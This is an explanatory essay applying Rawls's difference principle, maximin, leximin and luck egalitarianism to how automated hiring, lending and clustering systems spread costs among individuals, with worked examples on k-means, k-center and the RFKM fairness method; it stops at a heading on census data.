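# Rawls's difference principle and luck egalitarianism as guides to who bears the costs of automated decisions

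## How automated decisions place costs on particular people

Distributive justice is the part of political philosophy about how benefits and burdens should be divided among people. Two of its best-known theories are John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequality only where it helps the people who have least, and luck egalitarianism, which permits inequality that comes from people's own choices but not from luck. Philosophers developed both with whole societies and whole lives in mind. Computer scientists have since used them to judge software that sorts, scores and selects people, because its mistakes harm some people more than others.

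*Representativity Fairness in Clustering* (Deepak P and Abraham, 2020) uses a hiring scenario to show how sorting people into groups can itself be unfair. An employer advertises one job and receives several thousand applications, far more than anyone at the firm can read. A program sorts them by similarity into a few dozen groups. The employer reads one application from each group, decides whether to reject or shortlist it, and applies that decision to everybody in the group. The decision suits the application that the employer read, and probably suits others that closely resemble it. The less an application resembles that one, the less reason there is to think the decision fits, but the applicant is still rejected or shortlisted with the rest of the group.

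To see who loses, suppose a group has five applicants with 2, 3, 3, 4 and 10 years of experience, and the program compares them only on that. The employer can choose any one of the five files to read, and that file decides the outcome for all five. The choice determines how much each applicant's experience differs from the experience in the file.

| File the employer reads | Distances of the five applicants (2, 3, 3, 4 and 10 years) | Sum | Largest |
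|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1, 0, 0, 1, 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 years | 2, 1, 1, 0, 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 years | 8, 7, 7, 6, 0 | 28 | 8 |

A program that looks for the most typical file will pick one with three years of experience, so the applicant with ten years is judged on the record of someone with less than a third of that. More groups would help, but the employer would have to read another file for each one, and the grouping was meant to save that time. Deepak P and Abraham call a person's closeness to the file that stands for the group "representativity", and they treat the distance as a cost to that person. This is a simplification, since a weak candidate placed in a strong group gains from the mismatch, but it gives every applicant a number.

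### Wrong answers and the burden list

Many systems skip the grouping and give each person a separate yes or no. Computer scientists call such a system a classifier. A bank's classifier might predict from income and credit history whether an applicant will repay a loan, with "will repay" as the positive answer. A false positive is a yes for someone who will not repay, and a false negative is a no for someone who would have. The textbook chapter *Classification* defines the false negative rate as the share of real repayers whom the classifier turns down, and the false positive rate as the share of real defaulters whom it approves. If 80 of 100 applicants would repay and the bank refuses 8 of those 80, its false negative rate is 10 percent. If it lends to 5 of the other 20, its false positive rate is 25 percent.

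Whether a false positive or a false negative hurts the person being judged depends on what the designers chose to call positive. In lending, if "positive" means "will repay", a false negative is a wrongful refusal. In a program that predicts crime, "positive" usually means "will reoffend", so a false positive can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended.

No realistic classifier avoids both errors, so its designers have to trade one against the other. They assign a loss, a number for how bad each combination of prediction and truth is, and look for the classifier with the lowest average loss over the population. If both errors count equally, the best rule is to lend whenever the chance of repayment exceeds one half. Suppose instead that the bank counts a default as four times as bad as refusing a customer who would have repaid. Lending to someone who repays with probability p then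 has an expected loss of 4(1 − p), and refusing has an expected loss of p, so lending is better only if p is above 0.8. The bank's estimate of its own costs therefore leads it to refuse every applicant with a 75 percent chance of repaying, although three in four of them would have repaid.

An average also does not show how the loss is spread. Ten wrongful refusals among 100 people, each with a loss of 1, give an average loss of 0.1, and so does an inconvenience of 0.1 to each of the 100. Telling these cases apart requires looking at each person separately. A person's *burden* is the cost that person bears because of an automated decision or grouping, and a design's *burden list* is the list of burdens of everyone affected, with one number per person. Each row of distances in the table above is a burden list.

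The closest published idea to a burden list is the "benefit profile" in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018), which records how each person's predicted outcome compares with the outcome that person deserved. For yes/no decisions, the benefit must be lowest for people who deserved a yes and got a no, and highest for people who deserved a no and got a yes. A burden list reverses this order, so the burden is highest for people who deserved a yes and got a no.

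Every design has a burden list, even one that involves no software, such as an employer reading the first hundred applications and throwing away the rest, or drawing lots. Unless every decision is perfect, some of the numbers on the list will be above zero. Whoever picks the design therefore picks who bears the burdens and how large they are, even if nobody writes the list down.

### Rawls's two principles and maximin

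Rawls's theory, justice as fairness, consists of two principles. In their later wording, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, the first gives each person the same claim to a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, liberty of the person and the vote. The second sets two conditions on social and economic inequalities. They must attach to positions that are open to all under fair equality of opportunity, which means that people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them have the same prospects, whether their families are rich or poor. They must also satisfy the difference principle, which requires them to be "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society".

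Rawls ranks the difference principle last. Equal liberties take priority over the whole second principle, and within that principle, fair equality of opportunity takes priority over the difference principle. A government may not, for instance, exempt college students from a military draft on the ground that educated workers make the economy grow, even if the growth would help the poor. The reference entry *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)* adds that the ban on such trades holds under "reasonably favorable conditions", so it is not quite absolute.

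Some burdens of automated decisions may therefore fall under a higher-ranking principle before the difference principle applies. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that the liberties principle has little bearing on typical systems, such as those for hiring or insurance premiums, and that the second principle is relevant instead. That seems right for insurance, but it is less obvious for bail and sentencing, where an error can take away someone's freedom.

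The encyclopedia illustrates the difference principle with imaginary economies, each with a poorest, a middle and a richest group. In one, everybody has an income of 10,000. In another, the three groups have 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000, and in a third they have 30,000, 90,000 and 150,000. The difference principle selects the third. It rejects equality at 10,000 because inequality can make everyone better off, and it rejects the economy with the 500,000 incomes because the poorest could do better. The least advantaged in this example are a social group with a typical income, and the principle ranks whole economies. Rawls meant it for the basic structure, which is a society's main institutions taken together.

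Most algorithms that are justified by citing the difference principle use a simpler rule, maximin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which selects the option whose worst outcome is better than that of any other option. Rawls did not think it a good general guide to such choices, and he relied on further arguments for the difference principle. Applied to burdens, maximin selects the design whose largest individual burden is smallest. If bᵢ(d) is the burden of person i under design d, this is the d that minimises maxᵢ bᵢ(d).

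In the job example, maximin requires the employer to read the file with 4 years of experience. The largest burden is then 6, compared with 7 or 8 under the alternatives, although the total burden is slightly higher than necessary. Maximin gives no special priority to the applicant with ten years of experience. The design that spares this applicant entirely ranks last of the three because it leaves someone else with a burden of 8.

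Maximin ranks two designs equally if their largest burdens are the same, as with burdens of 6, 2, 1 and burdens of 6, 5, 0. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on. Here the first design ranks higher because its second-largest burden is 2, not 5.

Maximin can require other people to forgo much more than the worst-off person gains. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Maximin ranks the first model higher because its lowest benefit is 0.02 greater. Heidari and colleagues prefer the second, and propose a family of measures that give extra weight to low benefits without giving them absolute priority. As that weight grows without limit, the ranking these measures produce becomes leximin.

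### Luck egalitarianism

Maximin and leximin do not take into account how the worst-off person came to be worst off, which luck egalitarians think is the main question. They hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own, but that inequality can be just when it reflects choice or fault.

Luck egalitarianism needs an account of which kinds of luck count, since people also choose to take risks. The usual starting point is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck and brute luck, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* sets out. Option luck is the outcome of a risk that a person accepted, should have anticipated and could have declined. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has good option luck. Brute luck is the outcome of risks that are not deliberate gambles of this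 kind. Someone who suddenly goes blind from a genetic condition has bad brute luck. If that person could have bought suitable insurance at a reasonable price and turned it down, the blindness is still brute luck, but the resulting poverty is, on Dworkin's account, at least partly option luck.

The applicant with ten years of experience did not choose the groups or the file that the employer read, so the burden of 7 looks like brute luck. If a borrower's credit record is bad because they made a speculative bet, their burden is closer to option luck. For a luck egalitarian, two people can therefore have very different complaints even if they have the same number in a list of burdens.

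Readers who come to luck egalitarianism through computer science may meet a different version of it. Deepak P and Abraham describe it as the view that inequalities are justified as long as they benefit the victims of bad luck. That is closer to the difference principle with "unlucky" in place of "least advantaged" than to standard luck egalitarianism, which allows inequalities that result from free choice even if they benefit nobody.

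### Individual and group fairness

Research on fair machine learning distinguishes individual fairness from group fairness, a division that cuts across the one between Rawls and the luck egalitarians. Individual fairness concerns the treatment of single persons, and usually requires that similar people get similar treatment. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues formally defined it in 2012. Group fairness concerns the averages or rates of demographic groups. It might require, for example, that a bank approve the same share of men and women, or wrongly refuse the same share of each.

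Group fairness became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a program that many US states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. But black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, which is also a kind of equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts how computer scientists then proved that, except in highly unusual circumstances, no imperfect predictor can meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

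Equal rates for groups guarantee little to any individual member. A bank that approves 60 percent of men and 60 percent of women has equal rates even if it chooses the men with care and the women at random. A creditworthy woman rejected at random has a complaint that the approval rates don't show. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, describes a case where group parity itself causes harm. If men reoffend more often than women, requiring equal rates of "high risk" labels could keep women in prison longer although they pose less danger.

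A burden list records the burden on each person. Averaging those burdens within groups gives a group measure, but the group with the worst average may not include the person with the largest burden. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that egalitarian theories fit individual fairness as well as group fairness, because individual fairness requires someone to decide which features make two people "similar", and a view about justice can guide that decision.

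### How the theories entered machine learning

*Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, November 2016), a preprint now titled *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, is an early and explicit borrowing from Rawls. It studies a lender who each day sees one applicant from each of several groups and can grant one loan. The lender does not know at first how each group's data relates to creditworthiness, and learns only from the loans it grants. The fairness rule requires that, with high probability, there is no day on which a less creditworthy applicant has a better chance of the loan than a more creditworthy one. The algorithm therefore chooses at random among the leading applicants while it cannot yet tell them apart, and increasingly favours the best one as its estimates improve. Joseph and colleagues proved that this slows learning by a factor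 that grows with the number of groups and of recorded features.

Despite its title, the paper formalises fair equality of opportunity, not the difference principle, which ranks below it. The rule protects better applicants from losing to worse ones, but it does not guarantee anything to the least creditworthy applicant, who may never get a loan.

A year later Binns called the field's references to political philosophers "limited and somewhat ad-hoc". He asked whether fairness should mean an equal chance of some benefit or the least possible harm to the least advantaged, and he introduced luck egalitarianism as a test of which facts about a person a model may use. In 2018 Heidari and colleagues took up another of Rawls's ideas, the veil of ignorance. They asked which model someone would choose if they knew they would be one of the people judged but not which one.

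The difference principle came into use more slowly. *Exploring Rawlsian Fairness for K-Means Clustering* (2022) suggests one reason, that researchers had settled on individual and group fairness because these are easy to compute. It presents its method as the first to apply Rawls's ideas to the automatic grouping of data, although Deepak P and Abraham had cited the difference principle two years earlier. By 2025 the principle was familiar enough to appear as a numbered definition, still worded in terms of the least advantaged "members of society", in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a paper on training one model across many separate holders of data.

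## The case for putting the worst-off person first

Rawls's case for the difference principle starts from the idea that people do little to deserve their starting points in life. Nobody earns a rich family or a talent for mathematics, yet both strongly affect a person's later income. If nobody deserves these advantages, the people who have them cannot claim the extra income by right, and an equal division is the natural default. Rawls accepts inequality only because higher pay for some people can leave everyone with more. For instance, high pay for surgeons helps poor patients if it attracts capable people to surgery and those patients can get treatment.

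*Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) discusses Rawls's reply to the objection that the difference principle is biased towards the poorest. Rawls argues that the better off have already benefited from talent and social position, so counting their further gains as valuable in themselves would favour them twice.

Automated decisions give some people a similar undeserved advantage. In the hiring example, applicants with three years of experience can have a burden of zero mainly because other applicants have similar careers. They did not earn that advantage, and the applicant with ten years did nothing wrong by being unusual. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) connects Rawls to AI at the level of institutions and argues that egalitarian norms apply to AI where it shapes the basic structure of society.

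### Reciprocity

In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls presents the difference principle as a principle of reciprocity. Roughly, everyone who cooperates should end up better off than under an equal division. Suppose an equal division would give everyone $30,000, because the taxes needed to achieve it would leave people little reason to train or work hard. In figures from Otsuka, a moderate-tax policy gives the poorer half of society $50,000 and the richer half $75,000, while a low-tax policy gives them $40,000 and $100,000. The difference principle selects moderate taxes. Its main rival, restricted utility, selects low taxes, because they produce a higher average ($70,000 against $62,500) while keeping everyone above a decent minimum.

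Both policies leave everyone better off than equality does, so mutual gain alone does not decide between them. Rawls imagines a society that starts from equality and cuts taxes on high earners step by step. At first each cut benefits both groups. Eventually the poorer group's income peaks, here at $50,000, and any further cut benefits the richer group at the poorer group's expense. Rawls thinks that reciprocity requires the better off to stop there. Otsuka objects that a society need not consider the policies in this order. It could compare equality directly with low taxes and find that everyone gains. Moving from there to moderate taxes would hurt the richer group, so the same reasoning would favour keeping taxes low.

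Otsuka's own defence replaces mutual gain with a test from the philosophers Thomas Scanlon and Thomas Nagel, under which a policy must be justifiable to each person on grounds that the person could not reasonably reject. Under moderate taxes, the richer group has 50% more than the poorer group. Low taxes would give the richer group another $25,000 and leave the poorer group $10,000 worse off. Under low taxes, members of the poorer group can object both that they have less than others and that they have less than they could have had. Under moderate taxes, the richer group can make only the second objection. This difference also offers an answer to Robert Nozick, who asked why talented people could not just as reasonably demand as much as possible for themselves.

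### The veil of ignorance

In his better-known argument, Rawls asks which principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own talents, class or luck. Any of them might end up in the worst place in society, so he argues that they would make that place as good as possible. He defended this caution only under certain conditions, which automated decisions may not meet, and the economist John Harsanyi rejected it even for whole societies.

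Otsuka thinks people behind the veil would choose restricted utility, but that the veil is the wrong test. He argues from a case of Nagel's, in which a family with one healthy and one disabled child must choose where to live. In the city, the healthy child would have a welfare of 20 and the disabled child 10. In the suburb, they would have 25 and 6. The suburb has the higher total, but Otsuka favours the city because the disabled child is worse off and has the stronger claim.

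Now suppose there is only one child, with an even chance of being healthy or disabled. The child's expected welfare is 15 in the city and 15.5 in the suburb, and Otsuka favours the suburb, since the possible gains and losses belong to the same child. Reasoning behind the veil treats the family with two children as if it had one, because it turns different people's lives into possible outcomes for a single chooser. It therefore ignores the fact that one person loses so that another can gain. If Otsuka is right, the best argument for the difference principle depends on what justification others can give to the person who does worst, not on how cautious anyone would be behind a veil.

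### Three designs for three people

The same arguments apply to burdens, except that lower numbers are better. Suppose a firm can choose among three designs of a system that affects three people.

| Design | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total | Largest burden | Which rules select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 | Lowest total |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 4 | Leximin; maximin (tied with C) |
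| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | Strict equality; maximin (tied with B) |

Person 3 can object to A much as the poorer group objected to low taxes. Under A, person 3 bears 7 instead of 4 so that persons 1 and 2, who bear less than person 3 either way, can bear even less. Persons 1 and 2 can object that they bear 3 under B instead of 1. But B adds 2 to each of their burdens, while A adds 3 to person 3's, and even under B they bear less than person 3.

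If C is the benchmark of equality, mutual gain also rules out A, because person 3 would do better under equality. But if the best equal design gave everyone a burden of 8, everyone would do better under either A or B, and mutual gain would again not decide between them.

Strict equality favours C because everyone bears the same burden. The difference principle does not require C, since closing the gap between burdens of 3 and 4 does nothing for person 3. Compared with B, C makes two people worse off and nobody better off, which is called levelling down. Derek Parfit made this a well-known objection to egalitarianism. If equality is good in itself, C is better than B in one respect, although it is better for nobody. An egalitarian might reply that person 3 could resent having the largest burden. But if that resentment is itself a burden, person 3's total under B is more than 4. C then makes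 person 3 better off, so choosing it is not levelling down.

Maximin ranks B and C equally, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of B, whose second-largest burden is 3, compared with 4 for C. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls gave a version of the difference principle that works like leximin, but he thought it unnecessary in practice because he expected changes for the better off to affect the worst off too. In his later book, he breaks ties between economic systems by choosing the one where the better off have less. Otsuka credits the philosopher Frances Kamm with noticing that this is levelling down, and adds that it contradicts the earlier version.

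Ranking software systems by their worst case often produces ties, because most systems fail completely for somebody and so have a lowest score of zero. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) ranked search and recommendation systems this way. In one 2021 search task, 83 percent of the entries tied, as did all 21 film recommenders in another comparison. Leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the next-worst cases, left no ties among the film recommenders.

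Leximin has its own limitation. Diaz points out that it ranks systems exactly as the average does when outcomes have only two possible values, such as right and wrong. If every wrongful refusal counts as a burden of 1 and every other decision as 0, leximin ranks the design with the fewest wrongful refusals first. Maximin ranks all designs with at least one wrongful refusal as equally bad. The difference principle is therefore a distinctive guide only when burdens come in degrees, as the distances in the hiring example do, or when designers compare risks or group averages instead of individual outcomes.

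### When a new design changes who is worst off

In the three-person example, nobody ever has a larger burden than person 3. But changing the design often changes who is worst off. Rawls uses "the least advantaged" to mean whoever is in the lowest position, so the term can refer to different people under different arrangements. Otsuka argues that a justification must address particular people, which is harder when those people swap places.

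The employer in the hiring example faces this problem. Reading the four-year file instead of the ten-year file raises the ten-year applicant's burden from 0 to 6 and cuts the two-year applicant's from 8 to 2. Each applicant can complain that one of the choices leaves them 6 worse off than the other would. To compare such complaints, Otsuka also considers how badly off each person ends up and how far behind others they are. The two-year applicant's complaint is stronger on both counts, because a burden of 8 is larger than 6 and the best-placed person has 0 in either case. The test therefore supports the same choice as maximin.

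Otsuka accepts that the balance of complaints might favour restricted utility over the difference principle if restricted utility gave some people much more and cost the worst off very little. The difference principle then follows from a more basic aim, to make the strongest complaint as weak as possible, together with assumptions about how taxes affect incomes. Automated decisions may distribute burdens differently from the way those assumptions describe.

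### MinMax fairness

Some computer scientists apply Rawls directly to prediction errors, in an approach called MinMax fairness. They argue that the many competing definitions of fairness are each open to reasonable objections, and compare this with the deadlock among theories of justice that Rawls hoped to break. They attribute unfairness to false generalisation. A credit model predicts that people will behave like others with similar records, so it can score an unusual person on what other people did, often because of traits that the person did not choose.

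Behind a veil of ignorance, nobody would know which traits might count against them, so they would want protection for anyone the model served badly, not only for members of listed groups. The argument's last step is to measure how well a model serves people by the size of its errors about them, so that making the lowest benefit as high as possible means making the largest error as small as possible.

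The method gives extra weight to the people about whom the model makes the largest errors, then retrains it. In an illustration with ten past borrowers, one had repaid a loan but resembled four who defaulted. All five lived in a suburb, had no permanent job and had never travelled abroad, and the only recorded difference between this borrower and the other four was a past student loan. The model estimated this borrower's chance of default at 0.475, above the cut-off of 0.4. Giving this borrower double weight reduced the estimate to 0.311, and the model then classified all ten correctly. A rule requiring similar approval rates for two ethnic groups would have done worse here, because it would have meant approving four of these five borrowers, at least three of whom defaulted.

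The method works here because the student loan distinguishes the borrower who repaid from the other four. Without that information, all five records would be identical, and the model would have to give them the same estimate. Ordinary training would set that estimate at about 0.8, the share who defaulted, with an error of 0.8 for the borrower who repaid and 0.2 for each of the others. Minimising the largest error would set it at 0.5, making the error 0.5 for everyone. The lender would still refuse all five, and its estimates for four of them would be worse.

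The formal definition of MinMax fairness also differs from the method. It demands parity, counting a model as fair if the model does not make more systematic errors for any subgroup than for others. If each person counts as a subgroup and burdens measure errors, C meets this definition and B does not. The definition can require levelling down, which advocates say their approach avoids. The method does not require it, but still needs a way to break ties.

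### Leben's alternative

Derek Leben, a professor of business ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, also draws on Rawls in his book *AI Fairness* (2025). According to Miller's *In AI Fairness, Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice*, the book's core principles include autonomy, equal treatment and equal impact. They require systems to reach a minimally acceptable level of accuracy, avoid using irrelevant attributes and provide equal opportunity. Leben also asks which attributes are relevant, for example whether a model may use how long people charge their phones at night or their parents' level of education.

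None of these requirements is maximin. The ban on irrelevant attributes and the concern with opportunity are closer to fair equality of opportunity than to the difference principle. A minimum level of accuracy also differs from maximin, because it requires no further improvement once a system reaches it. If it applies only to average accuracy, it may not protect the person with the largest burden at all.

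Leben is also less optimistic than advocates of MinMax fairness about finding one definition of fairness for every case. Bridging the Gaps' *AI Fairness* (2025), which introduces an interview with him, explains that organisations must decide which of the conflicting measures to prioritise.

### Levelling down in machine learning

Many methods in fair machine learning require parity between groups, and some can produce designs like C. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) examines equalized odds, which requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. One common method keeps an existing model but changes the score that each group needs for a positive answer. This can trade one kind of error for another, but it cannot make the model better at telling people apart. If the model is less accurate for one group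 at every cut-off, the method achieves parity by making its answers for the other group less accurate. It does this by choosing at random between two cut-offs, so two patients with identical records can get different answers.

Suppose a model detects 90 percent of cases of a disease in one group and 70 percent in another, with the same rate of false alarms. Lowering detection in the better-served group to 70 percent would satisfy equalized odds. But for every 100 patients with the disease in that group, 20 more would go undiagnosed, and nobody in the other group would get better care.

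Weerts and colleagues note that the result can be different when people compete for a limited number of places. If a firm can interview only 20 applicants, wrongly rejecting someone from one group opens a place for someone from another. The rejection is still unfair to that applicant, but it is not levelling down, because somebody gains.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2024) call the wider problem "strict egalitarianism by default" in *The unfairness of fair machine learning*. A developer who requires parity makes strict equality the goal, perhaps without meaning to defend it. The Broodle's *Health care bias is dangerous but so are fairness algorithms* objects to formal definitions of fairness that make AI less accurate for every group, and calls for "leveling up" instead.

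Measures of inequality can also favour levelling down. Diaz gives an example in which one system gives four users benefits of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. If the users are listed in the same order, the second system is worse for all of them. It still scores better on the Gini coefficient, a common measure of economic inequality, because its benefits are slightly more equal.

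Maximin never requires levelling down, because making better-off people worse off does not reduce the largest burden, but it does not forbid it either. In the disease example, the model misses 30 percent of cases in the worse-served group both before and after the change, so maximin ranks the two designs equally. Leximin rejects the change because the share of missed cases in the other group rises from 10 to 30 percent. Neither rule improves detection for the worse-served group if every available design misses 30 percent of that group's cases. Those patients need a more informative test or better data, which changing the cut-offs cannot provide.

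## Who is poorly represented when people are grouped

Some burdens arise before anyone accepts or refuses a person. In the hiring example, they depended partly on how a program had grouped the applicants. K-means, one of the most popular grouping methods, keeps people close overall to the case that represents them, but it can leave a few unusual people far from theirs. The difference principle suggests looking at those people first, and since 2020 several computer scientists have tried to build that idea into k-means.

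### How k-means works

Clustering means sorting records automatically into groups, or clusters, of similar records. k-means treats each record as a point whose coordinates are numbers, such as years of experience and a test score. The straight-line distance between two points measures how different the two people are. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program then does the following:

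1. It places k representatives, often at random.
2. It puts each person in the cluster of the nearest representative.
3. It moves each representative to the average position of the people in its cluster.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes cluster.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase the sum of the squared distances between people and their representatives. Step 2 assigns each person to the nearest representative, and step 3 moves each representative to the average position of its group, which is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the group's members. The program therefore always stops, but it may not stop at the best grouping, so users often run it many times from different starting points.

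An example from Deepak P and Abraham has five people, at (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (3,3) and (5,5), and two clusters. k-means can stop with the first four people in one cluster and (5,5) alone in the other. The person at (3,3) is then 1.77 from their cluster's representative, while (5,5) is at distance zero from its own. If (3,3) joins (5,5) instead, both are 1.41 from their representative, which is now the largest distance. Four of the five people are closer to their representative than before, and only (5,5) is farther away.

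K-means minimises the sum of squared distances, which is 5.50 in the first grouping and 5.33 in the second, so the second is better by that measure. Deepak P and Abraham write that k-means prefers the first, which does have the lower average distance (0.88 against 0.96). The program can miss the second grouping because (3,3) is nearer to the representative of the first four people than to (5,5), so step 2 never moves it. Here a more thorough search would help the worst-off person even if nobody were aiming for fairness.

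The second grouping does reduce individual fairness. The person at (3,3) is more similar to (1,2) and (2,1) than to (5,5), but now shares a decision with (5,5). Deepak P and Abraham accept this and say their approach can separate similar people when that helps someone with few close neighbours.

### One group and three possible representatives

Changing the representative can also help, even if nobody changes cluster. Suppose a cluster has four people, at (2,1), (1,2), (2,3) and (5,2). Their average position is (2.5, 2), so k-means puts the representative there. The person at (5,2) is 2.50 away, and nobody else is more than 1.50 away.

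Moving the representative to (3,2) cuts the distance for (5,2) to 2.00 but increases it for the other three people. The distance rises from 1.12 to 1.41 for (2,1) and (2,3), and from 1.50 to 2.00 for (1,2). The average distance rises from 1.56 to 1.71.

Maximin selects (3,2) because that point minimizes the largest distance between the representative and anyone in the group. The people at (1,2) and (5,2) are 4 apart, so the representative must be at least 2 from one of them. Only their midpoint, (3,2), is within 2 of both, and the other two people are less than 2 from it.

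The person at (1,2) loses as much from the move as the person at (5,2) gains, and ends up jointly worst off. The move is still preferable under Otsuka's comparison of complaints, because the person at (5,2) would be 2.50 away without it, while the person at (1,2) is only 2.00 away with it.

Computer scientists had a name for the maximin version of this problem long before they took an interest in Rawls. If dᵢ is the distance between person i and their representative, three standard methods differ only in what they minimise:

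- k-median minimises the sum of the distances, Σ dᵢ.
- k-means minimises the sum of the squared distances, Σ dᵢ².
- k-center minimises the largest distance, maxᵢ dᵢ.

In their critique of the field, *Fair Clustering* (2024), Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues point out that k-center is already the Rawlsian objective, at least if distance measures how badly off each person is. They call k-median the utilitarian objective because it minimises total distance. The two methods give different answers in the four-person example.

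| Method | Representative | (2,1) | (1,2) | (2,3) | (5,2) | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-median | (2, 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| k-means | (2.5, 2) | 1.12 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 2.50 | 1.56 | 2.50 |
| k-center | (3, 2) | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.71 | 2.00 |

k-means comes out between the other two because squaring makes long distances count for more. At (2.5, 2), the person at (5,2) accounts for 6.25 of the total of 11. So k-means already gives some extra weight to people who are far away, just not enough to put the worst-off person first.

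None of the four people is at any of these three positions. A company can still open a shop at one of them, but an employer has to read a real file. Of the four files, (2,1) and (2,3) tie for both the lowest average distance and the lowest maximum distance, and either one leaves (5,2) at a distance of 3.16. Here k-median and k-center agree, and the employer cannot help the unusual applicant by choosing a different file.

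### RFKM and the price of the largest distance

Deepak P and Abraham start from strict equality. Two of their measures, the variance of the distances and an evenness score that computer scientists first used for sharing network resources, measure how close a clustering comes to it. Like the Gini coefficient, both can improve through levelling down, because they measure how even the distances are, not how large they are.

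They therefore also report the average distance and the largest distance. For the largest distance they cite the difference principle, along with their version of luck egalitarianism, as indirect inspiration. Their method, RFKM, adds two terms to the k-means objective. If Dᵢ is person i's squared distance, RFKM looks for the clustering that minimises

Σ Dᵢ + λ₁ Σ Dᵢ² + λ₂ maxᵢ Dᵢ

The first term is the k-means objective. The second squares the squared distances, so long distances count for much more. The third depends only on the person who is farthest from their representative in the whole dataset. In the main experiments, the weights on the two added terms are λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = a tenth of the number of records.

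Like k-means, RFKM alternates between moving the representatives and reassigning people. It moves each representative to a weighted average of its members' positions. Each member has a weight of 1 + 2λ₁Dᵢ, and the farthest person in the dataset gets roughly λ₂ more. The exact addition comes from a smooth approximation, because a maximum has no derivative where two people tie. In the four-person example, starting from (2.5, 2), the weights are 3.5 for (2,1) and (2,3), 5.5 for (1,2) and 13.9 for (5,2). The representative moves to about (3.37, 2), overshooting the objective's minimum at about (2.86, 2), and (1,2) becomes the farthest person. The next update pulls the representative back past its starting point. In this example, repeating the formula makes the representative swing from side to side without settling.

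The reassignment step also uses all three terms, and Deepak P and Abraham describe the third as resistance to moves that would increase the largest distance. But every term grows with the person's distance from the representative, so while the representatives are fixed, the best assignment for each person is to the nearest one, as in k-means. Any difference between the two methods comes from where they put the representatives.

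The minimum at (2.86, 2) leaves the person at (5, 2) with a distance of 2.14, which is better than 2.50 but worse than the 2.00 that maximin would achieve. The third term contributes very little to the improvement, since without it the minimum would be at about (2.85, 2). For the minimum to reach (3, 2), λ₂ would have to be at least 5, but with four people it is 0.4.

A weighted maximum differs from the priority Rawls had in mind because small gains to many people can outweigh a loss to the worst-off person. For a group of 100 people, λ₂ is 10. One clustering might give the worst-off person a squared distance of 9 and the other 99 people 4 each, while another gives the worst-off person 10 and the others 3.8 each. RFKM's objective is 2,160 for the first and about 2,016 for the second, so it ranks the second higher. Maximin ranks the first higher, however many other people would gain from the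 second. RFKM is closer to the measures Heidari and colleagues proposed.

### What the experiments measured

RFKM's main result is a 46.81 percent improvement in the largest distance, averaged over five datasets. Deepak P and Abraham compared it with k-means and with two algorithms for "proportional" clustering, which lets a large enough set of neighbouring people claim their own representative. They averaged the results of RFKM and k-means over 100 random starts.

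| Dataset | Records | Largest distance, k-means | Largest distance, best rival | Largest distance, RFKM | Reduction from best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.63 | 2% |
| Yeast | 1,484 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 9% |
| Wireless | 2,000 | 35.84 | 35.84 | 31.20 | 13% |
| Avila | 20,867 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 14.28 | 67% |
| Letter | 20,000 | 17.81 | 16.74 | 16.74 | 0% |

RFKM reduces the distance by an average of about 18 percent compared with the best competing method, or about 6 percent without Avila. The 46.81 percent figure appears to come from dividing each gain over k-means by RFKM's own, smaller distance. On Avila, that turns a fall from 43.00 to 14.28 into a gain of 201 percent, which dominates the average.

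The Avila dataset is unusual because its farthest record under k-means is about 25 times as far from its representative as the average record. RFKM can improve a lot on k-means when a few records are this extreme, and an organisation with such data might see a similar benefit. But Avila also had the largest increase in average distance, from 1.70 to 1.92, or 13 percent. Over all five datasets, the average distance was 4.97 percent higher than with k-means, which seems a modest increase.

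Two gaps limit what an employer or a bank can learn from the experiments. They do not compare RFKM with k-center, which directly targets the largest distance, so they do not establish that RFKM is a good way to reduce that distance. The datasets also describe flowers, yeast proteins, wireless signals, handwriting in an old Bible and printed letters, not decisions about people, so a shorter distance in them does not correspond to a fairer decision.

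### Women and men in census data

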